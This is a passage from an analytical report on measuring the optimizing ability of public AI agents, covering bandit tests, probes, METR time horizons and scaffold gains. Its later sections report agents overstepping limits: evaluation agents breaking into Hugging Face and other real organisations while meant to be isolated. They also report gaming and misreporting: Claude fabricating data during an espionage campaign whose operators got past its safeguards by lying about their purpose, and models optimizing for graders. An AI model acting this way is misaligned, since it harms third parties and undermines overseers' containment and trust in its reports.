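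Arghal and colleagues then tested the agent on grids where it had to fetch a key to unlock a door on the way to the goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed the key, the agent collected it in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the agent pursued the objective in its prompt but was sometimes diverted by a learned pattern, so it doesn't fit entirely into either category.

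A more demanding test uses a function whose formula the model cannot see. The model submits an input, receives a value and tries again. If the tester has just made up the function, the model cannot recall the answer. How much a success proves depends on the feedback, as Nie, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*. A customer who says the coffee is too hot tells the barista what to change and in which direction. One who says the temperature is wrong tells the barista only what to change, and one who rates the coffee three out of ten gives neither piece of information. The researchers report that models could solve a bumpy function on which OPRO, the loop that shows a model its earlier scores, had failed, once the feedback indicated a direction. But the environment then does part of the search. With scores alone, a model has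 to infer the direction from its own earlier attempts, and Nie, Cheng and colleagues leave open whether models do this internally.

### When early evidence misleads

Sometimes an optimizer has to choose an option that looks worse in order to learn more about it. The standard test of this is the multi-armed bandit. A player has several buttons, each with its own unknown chance of paying out, and sees a result only for the button pressed.

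*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a game with five buttons. One button gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. A "greedy" player, who presses each button once and then always presses the one with the best average, often gets stuck on a worse button. The best button gives nothing on its first press with probability 0.4, and at least one of the others gives a reward on its first press with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. If both happen, the player never returns to the best button, because its average stays at zero and the average of a button that has given a reward is always above zero. The player gets stuck this way in about 35% of games (0.4 × 0.87).

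The researchers counted how often a player never pressed the best button in the second half of a 100-round game. The greedy player did this in 48% of games, and two standard bandit algorithms did it in 1% and 2%. GPT-4 with the plainest prompt did it in five of its ten games. Results were similar in a 500-round experiment, so more time did not help.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also varied the prompt in five ways, and only one of the ten GPT-4 set-ups in the main experiment explored well. Its prompt hinted at the need to explore, asked for written reasoning, and replaced the raw record of the game with each button's average so far. In 3% of 40 further games of 200 rounds, this set-up never chose the best button in the second half. With the raw record restored, the figure was 12%. The scaffold computed those averages, and they point out that in a larger problem, where each option is tried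 too few times to average, nobody may know how to write a useful summary. A tester who used only one of the other nine set-ups could have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 could not explore.

Later work is consistent with this. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settled early on a worse option unless the prompt told them to explore. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites evidence that having a model carry out a classical exploration algorithm step by step can work much better than relying on prompting alone to make it explore.

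*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, August 2026) isolated the effect of learned associations by changing the names of three options, worth 75, 50 and 25 points. In one version, the best option was labelled "Highest" and the worst "Lowest". A second version swapped these labels, and a control version used random strings for all three. The score is normalised regret, which is 0 for a player who always picks the best option and 1 for one who always picks the worst.

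| Model | Random labels | Helpful labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

UCB1, a standard algorithm that sees only the rewards, scores 0.15. With random labels, two of the models matched it, though the payouts had no random variation, so one press of each button was enough to find the best. Qwen3 and OLMo were able to explore, but misleading labels kept them mostly on an option called "Highest" that paid the least. Gemini was much steadier here, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing task where the misleading labels drew on general knowledge. All three are small or inexpensive models by 2026 standards, and each condition had only ten runs, so the numbers may not carry over to the strongest models. Still, helpful labels produced nearly perfect scores from models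 that had hardly explored, so a good result on a task with ordinary, truthful names is poor evidence of optimizing.

A tester also can't settle the question by reading the model's written reasoning. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their traces. But the strength of that stated intention did not correlate with two measures of how novel the chosen actions were, and correlated only weakly with a third. The paper attributes this to a lack of ability, since the models acted on their stated intentions but stayed close to what they had already tried.

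### Does a model use the abilities it has?

A model that fails such a test may lack an ability or may not be applying it. Everitt and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, devised a measure to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀]),

where E[R] is the agent's average result, E[R₀] is the average from random choices, and E[R*] is the best average possible with the abilities the agent has. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds one of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.5/3, or 0.5. A weak model can score 1 if it does everything it can.

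E[R*] is hard to estimate. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the researchers asked the same model only for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. They used the simulated builder's average result as E[R*].

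Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All of the models measured each block fewer times when measurement was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved the results, but they still fell well short of the simulated builder's. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a property of the models and not only of the block-tower tasks.

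This shortfall is an elicitation gap that can be detected without comparing prompts, because the same model was more careful when it had only one thing to do. A scaffold that made each measurement a separate call might close much of the gap. Everitt and colleagues did not use one, and they left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Their method also needs tasks that can be split into separately testable parts, and few real objectives split as neatly as building a block tower.

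*Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, found what looks like the opposite fault. In tests designed to provoke it, the agents showed a tendency to continue with unsafe or impossible tasks an average of 80.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, at 63.3% and 65.5%.

Such persistence is not evidence of optimizing. A system that matched each screen to the usual next click would also keep clicking, while an optimizer would notice that no available click leads to the objective.

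### Evidence from inside the model

The search criterion concerns structure, so direct evidence for it has to come from a model's internals. As a network processes text, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program, to read a particular fact from these activations, such as the position of the goal square.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the grid agent. The better type identified what was in a square about 70% of the time. It located walls imprecisely, but even on the largest grids it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe read out, so some apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been the agent's mistakes about where things were. Probe errors could also account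 for part of that figure.

Another probe predicted the agent's next several moves at once. Using activations from just before the first move, it predicted that move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations from before the model began its written reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This suggests a rough plan, but a probe that detected only the general direction of the goal would also beat guessing, since routes tend to repeat the same move.

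A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations at the places where their probes had found the map. When they did this one layer at a time, the agent's moves stayed the same. The moves changed only when they altered all layers together, and only at certain positions in the text. They therefore do not claim that the map causes the moves.

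Interventions have worked better in three other cases. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. Before the line began, the model's activations represented words that could end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a different word, it could write a line leading up to that word.

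Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which can propose a move without the program's usual tree search. They replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. This worsened the network's choice of move most when its best line of play would reach that square two moves later.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, by trial and error and without a built-in planner. They used probes on the agent's activations to identify the routes along which it was going to push the boxes. When they changed the activations to represent a different route, the agent often followed it.

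These experiments show that training can produce planning that nobody programmed, but not that a network which plans in one domain can plan in others. The chess network's look-ahead can't help book a flight, and choosing a rhyme in advance is very different from comparing plans against an arbitrary objective. Failing to find search would be just as inconclusive, because researchers examine only some of a model's parts on some of its tasks. A single pass through a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can search, but a model that writes out long reasoning feeds each token back in and can continue for thousands of passes. It may list several plans and compare them in text. The search may also take place in the scaffold, as it does in AlphaEvolve, where probing the model would not reveal all of it.

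### An objective in the prompt and an objective of one's own

An agent can pursue an objective competently without keeping any objective once the prompt is gone. *The ground of optimization* uses the term retargetability for how far a tiny change to a system can give it a new target while it steers as well as before. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable because changing a few numbers in its memory would make it move the vase elsewhere. A tree is much less retargetable because making it grow leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells. Prompted agents are closer to the robot. When Arghal and colleagues swapped the start and the goal in the text of the grid, their agent did about as well with the new target.

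*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* is mainly concerned with objectives that training has fixed inside the model. In one example, developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and its behavior in training fits both. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would competently find those objects instead of the doors. Everitt and colleagues' measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so it would not identify such an objective, but they note that one could affect the score. If a developer had trained a model to keep its answers short, that could compete with the instruction to measure blocks carefully.

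Whether outsiders can build a capable agent from a released model depends only on how well it pursues the objectives they supply. The success rate R(M, s) counts completed tasks, whether or not the model would pursue anything on its own. Objectives or habits left over from training matter here when they lower that rate, as when the grid agent spends moves on a key that opens nothing.

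## What have publicly available models done as agents?

The measured record starts with *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether an agent could keep itself running without human help. An agent with this ability, which the paper calls autonomous replication and adaptation, can earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan fails. The researchers, who worked at ARC Evals, tested for this ability indirectly, using 12 tasks they considered easier than replication. An agent capable of replicating should therefore have passed most of them.

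### Four agents and twelve tasks

Three of the four agents used OpenAI's GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude. The simplest scaffold let the model run shell commands and write down its reasoning. The others also let it browse the web and delegate parts of a task to new copies of itself with an empty context. Each agent attempted each task once, with the model set to always produce the most likely next token.

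The four agents fully succeeded in nine of 48 runs. All four found a password in a file system, two placed a phone call through an online service, one listed the BBC's most-read articles, and at least one looked up a number on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing a language model on a rented server, and phishing a student who had agreed to be the target.

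The agents often produced plausible plans and carried out many individual steps correctly, then failed at the first real obstacle. One agent ended more than half of its uncompleted tasks in a repetitive loop. In the phishing task, an agent researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of a login page and got stuck signing up for web hosting. Another had to make its own scaffold restart after a crash. It tested its solution with a command that would have shut the agent itself down if the real scaffold had been running on that machine.

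Kinniment and colleagues concluded that casual users of these versions of GPT-4 and Claude were highly unlikely to come close to the replication threshold without fine-tuning. To test what such users could find, they used only public techniques and moderate effort. When a model refused a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would go ahead, so refusals did not explain the failures. But they said the results did not put an upper limit on what the models could do. They also could not rule out more capable agents in the near future, because scaffolds had received little research, fine-tuning was cheap, and larger models were coming. They had already seen a hint that fine-tuning could help. The released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version in nearly the same scaffold, although OpenAI's extra training had aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness.

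An independent programmer soon tested the claim by building another agent. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes a GPT-4 agent that ran on a laptop and could use a shell and the Chrome browser. The agent completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed, and also created a Bitcoin wallet. It partly succeeded at counting the dogs in a photograph. It sometimes wrote a script that called an image-recognition service, but then misread the reply and reported one dog instead of three. It failed three tasks, and the programmer did not test it on the last three.

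The set-up differed in that the programmer could edit each command before it ran, and reworded the password task because the model objected to it. Still, one person working alone got better results than four agents built by specialists, which confirms that the original results could be improved on. The improvement was small, though, and the agent still did not complete the hard tasks. The programmer expected it to fail the three it had not tried.

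### How METR computes a time horizon

Twelve tasks were too few to measure progress, and a count of completed tasks has no natural unit. After ARC Evals became METR, its researchers built a larger suite and measured each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to introduce the 50% time horizon.

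To compute it, METR has skilled people do the tasks and records their times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because P is one half when t equals h. The number β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 67% of half-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks.

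*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended, though people often read it that way. A task that takes a person 12 hours may take an agent much less time, or more.

The same curve gives the horizon for a stricter success rate. For 80%, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.8. If the curve held at still higher success rates, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about half a minute. The gap is narrower for some models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives about 55 and 20 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 80% horizon is the more relevant figure for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised on important work.

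### From four minutes to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists most of METR's series up to February 2026. The table adds values for GPT-5 from tdo, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from METR's own report, and Claude Mythos Preview from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a secondhand report that relies on The Information.

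| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min on METR's first suite, about 3 hours in the later series |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min on the first suite |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
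| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026, to selected organisations | roughly 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week, on a new suite |

The horizon grew about 180-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of these models were publicly available, so the growth is direct evidence about what outsiders can use. It is much weaker evidence of hidden ability in any single model, because each row is a different model with different training. The series would look the same even if no prompt could have got more out of GPT-4 than METR did.

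METR has revised its horizon estimates several times for the same models. A new task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the change to new tasks with a slightly different spread of difficulty. In March it corrected its modelling, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The main finding, a 180-fold rise in the horizon, holds even with a 57% revision, but comparisons between neighbouring rows are weak.

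The larger problem was that the suite had too few tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves to estimate its time horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee, compared with 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The lower end of the Opus 4.6 interval is above the estimate for GPT-5 but below the estimate for GPT-5.2. Lee therefore could not tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

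For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June 2026, METR published horizon estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, and did not consider them robust. The estimates can differ this much because of the shape of the curve. Suppose β is 0.8 and the longest tasks in a suite take eight hours. A model that solves 60% of those tasks has a horizon of about 13 hours, while one that solves 90% has a horizon of about 125 hours. A few results can therefore change the horizon greatly, and so can how testers count disputed runs. If a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, for instance, testers can count the run as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success, and each choice gives a different curve.

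The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for the models barely increased with length. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the steep rise in horizons between GPT-4 and o1 fell within that 2-to-30-minute range.

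In November 2026 METR published a new suite, which includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used it to evaluate public models on work relevant to AI research. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week comes from this update, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That rate fits the earlier series fairly well, since it would take Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to about 46 hours by September. The exponential trend in checkable software tasks has so far continued past the point where the old suite could measure it.

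### From the suite to the office

Software tasks with checkable results favour AI agents. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks punish a mistake. Witkin also objects that METR based its human completion times on a small and biased sample, and concludes that the graph reveals almost nothing of substance. The differences on METR's list are a good reason not to treat a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a programmer's job. But they give little reason to dismiss the rise in horizons, because the same limits applied to GPT-4 when its horizon was four minutes.

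OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's account. The agents thus completed fewer than half of the company's own research tasks lasting a few hours, at a time when METR's suite put a leading model's horizon at about a week.

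Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring model training and in 72% when answering technical questions. They succeeded in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run models for users, and in 29% when building environments for training and testing.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at an 80% success rate, agents could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. The task lengths he extrapolates from a general capability index to METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in a particular code base may work up to ten times as fast, so the same task counts as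 much shorter inside a company. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave the extrapolated task lengths three or four times as long as the company estimates.

Naam goes further and argues that progress on real work is much slower than the benchmark suggests, but that is harder to establish from these data. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The success rate would understate progress if staff handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suited the agents.

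At October's public prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day, and the heaviest-using tenth used about $23,000 worth. The agents' combined working time per researcher had grown from 4 hours a day to about 46. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months rather than lose the agents. An agent that fails at half its tasks can evidently be very useful to an expert who checks the results.

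These figures come from people who may have access to models that outsiders do not, and at Anthropic they certainly did. A METR investigation published on 5 November found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, explains that the systems responsible were unreleased and that human researchers stayed in control, largely using them as assistants. The finding is important for forecasts of AI progress, but it isn't evidence of what a released model can do in an outsider's scaffold.

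### Work without an answer key

The clearest failures of public models come from open-ended work, where success is hard to define. In two case studies, published in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. The team got a similar outcome when they repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol.

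Two papers are a very small sample. Judges who have already answered a question themselves may be hard to please, though they are also unusually well placed to notice a weak experiment. The point of failure is the most informative part of the result. The agents could write and run the code, which shows competence over many steps, but their experiments did not add up to an acceptable answer, and they had no way to test for that along the way.

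METR's November suite showed the same divide, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them clearly useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general capability index.

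A further METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, suggests that the existence of a verifier doesn't explain the whole difference. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The objective is a single number that a computer can measure. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR gave six models the record-holding program from March 2026 and up to $10,000 per run to make it faster.

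The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR compared these with human progress, which it estimated to take roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, per percentage point. It then computed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more than the person. The six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

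An agent that proposes changes, measures their effect and keeps what works is an optimizer under the broad definition, and two released models did this competently on a small budget. They started from a program that skilled people had already improved dozens of times, so even a 1% improvement was respectable. But extra money helped them less than it would have helped a person. The cost of human work is very uncertain, since it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. The project's maintainer considered about 70% of the agents' ideas usable in principle, though many were not very original.

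A checkable score can also pull an agent away from what its user wanted. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which anybody can use for $20 a month, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user is asking for. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user asked for. This is a commentator's impression from his own and other people's use. If it's right, the model pursues an objective well, and the difficulty is conveying the intended one.

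### A campaign of espionage

A user who can discard failed attempts doesn't need an agent with high reliability or good judgment on every task. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude Code, its publicly sold coding agent, for espionage. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. By Anthropic's account, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

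Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned how autonomous the operation had been. Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check the claim, and it had a commercial interest in showing that its model was powerful and its monitoring worked. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because if a person chooses the targets and decides when to proceed, the 80 or 90% of steps left to the model may include much of the labour but few of the decisions. Anthropic also reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the operators could not rely on its results without checking them.

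Even on a sceptical reading, outsiders put a model open to paying customers in their own scaffold and used it to help break into real organisations. They got around the model's safeguards by misrepresenting their purpose. This is strong evidence that a well-resourced group could build a scaffold of some use to attackers. It is weaker evidence about how much the agent could have done alone, because nobody outside has repeated the run and the people who made the remaining decisions were probably skilled.

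### Actions that nobody asked for

In 2026 several agents took serious actions that their operators had not requested, though the cases vary in how relevant they are to public models. In the largest case, in July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation would score them.

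By any behavioural standard, the agents competently pursued an objective over many steps, and they coordinated in ways nobody had designed. But this happened in a developer's own test, where a developer can give agents far more computing power than an ordinary customer would buy, use unreleased models, or remove safeguards. The breach shows what agents can do under such conditions, but not that a subscriber could have produced it with the released versions.

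That same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Opus 4.7 was publicly available, so at least one public model could carry out a real intrusion when placed in a suitable scaffold. The evaluators had built that scaffold and set the task, and the misconfiguration gave the agents access they should not have had.

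Such incidents come to light because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often agents behave this way. In a rare count, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. These occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Some runs contained more than one, so the actions were clustered rather than independent. The rate would apply to customers only if they used the same model with the same safeguards, tools and kind of task.

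## How much does a better prompt or scaffold add to the same model?

A better prompt could greatly improve the performance of early public language models. Some of GPT-3's first users found that leading the model through a problem step by step helped. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google described a systematic version called chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples that include the intermediate steps. Later that year, another group reported that adding "Let's think step by step" was often enough. In the OPRO experiments, that sentence more than doubled PaLM 2-L's score on GSM8K. A tester who asked such models only plain questions would have badly underestimated them.

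*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts gains like this on a common scale by estimating how much more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement from a bigger model. Most of the techniques surveyed matched the gain from a more than fivefold increase in training computation, and some matched the gain from a more than twentyfold increase. The estimates are based on previously published results. Some of the techniques are fine-tuning methods, which change the model and so fall outside the strict question, and each estimate applies only to the benchmark used to calculate it.

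### METR's experiment with GPT-4

By 2024, developers were training their models to follow instructions and use tools, so it was less clear how much outsiders could still add. METR tested this with GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server, cloning a simple game and answering questions with a web browser. Question answering and estimation made up about 60% of the weight.

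The researchers first ran several versions of GPT-4 in the same minimal scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, even with a demonstration of agent behaviour in its prompt. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. OpenAI's post-training therefore added 25 or 26 points, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

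They then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three steps:

1. They switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
2. They added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning, and adjusted the prompts.
3. They had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a second model picked one.

The second model was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions, so the last step involved some training. With all three changes, the agent succeeded on 38% of the tasks.

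METR did not find this 8-point gain statistically significant, since each of the two rates has a margin of error of about 6 points. If the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

METR also ran two scaffolds published by others, an AutoGPT release from August 2023 and a ReAct agent built with LangChain. Both did noticeably worse than the minimal scaffold with the same model. AutoGPT's poor reputation in 2023 was therefore partly due to its scaffold rather than GPT-4, although METR's better scaffolds still failed most of these tasks.

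The design could have distorted the comparison in either direction. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% is probably too low and the gain from post-training too high. On the other hand, METR left out many obvious techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service. Its tasks allowed only one submission, so it also excluded published methods that submit several answers and learn from the result of each. Such methods have produced some of the largest known gains, including Greenblatt's on ARC-AGI.

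### Large differences

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, compared five leading open-source agents that all used GPT-4o. On the 300 software problems of SWE-bench Lite, the best agent solved 147 and the other four solved between 102 and 119 each. Together, the five solved 184 different problems, but only 52 of those were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like a limit of the model is a limit of the scaffold.

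The count only partly supports this, because Hao and colleagues do not report repeating any of these runs. An agent with an even chance of solving a problem on each try has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five tries with an unchanged scaffold, and a 3% chance of solving it all five times. A second run of the best agent might therefore have solved some of the 37 problems it missed. Chance is less likely to explain the gaps of 9 to 15 percentage points between the best agent and the others. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites ten repeated runs of unchanged set-ups on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, whose scores differed by up to 6 points.

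Even larger differences appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what completes a level. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with how many people need. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, chose a plain scaffold to compare models from different companies on equal terms.

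In this scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how the scaffold handled the model's context. After every action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, so the next call had to work out the game again from past moves and brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two API settings, one that keeps the reasoning between calls and another, called compaction, that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

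OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later measured a similar effect in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It compared the standard scaffold, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it saves, with one that preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The comparison used games that ARC Prize does not publish.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that preserves reasoning |
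|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the scaffold improved the score more than raising the reasoning setting did. At the maximum setting, the whole test cost about $17,000 with the better scaffold, compared with $26,000 with the standard one. An outsider who used only the standard scaffold could have spent more and still missed over a third of the available score.

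Other developers have since raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games much further. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, report that it scored 100 with Tycho, a scaffold Lehmann helped build. With another scaffold, Retrodict, it scored 99.86 for about $26 per game. The score rose from 13.3 to 100 with no change to the model's weights. But developers can study the public games while they work, and Tycho's developers used all of them to choose between versions of the scaffold. The score of 100 therefore shows what the model could do with help from people who knew the test, and is weaker evidence of how it would do on games nobody has seen.

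### Small differences

For ordinary coding agents, changing the scaffold has usually mattered much less. In February 2026, METR checked whether using its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of the companies' products was leading it to underestimate models. It measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop. It measured GPT-5's in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates and compares several actions at each step.

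To see how much chance affected the results, METR recomputed the horizons many times from random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

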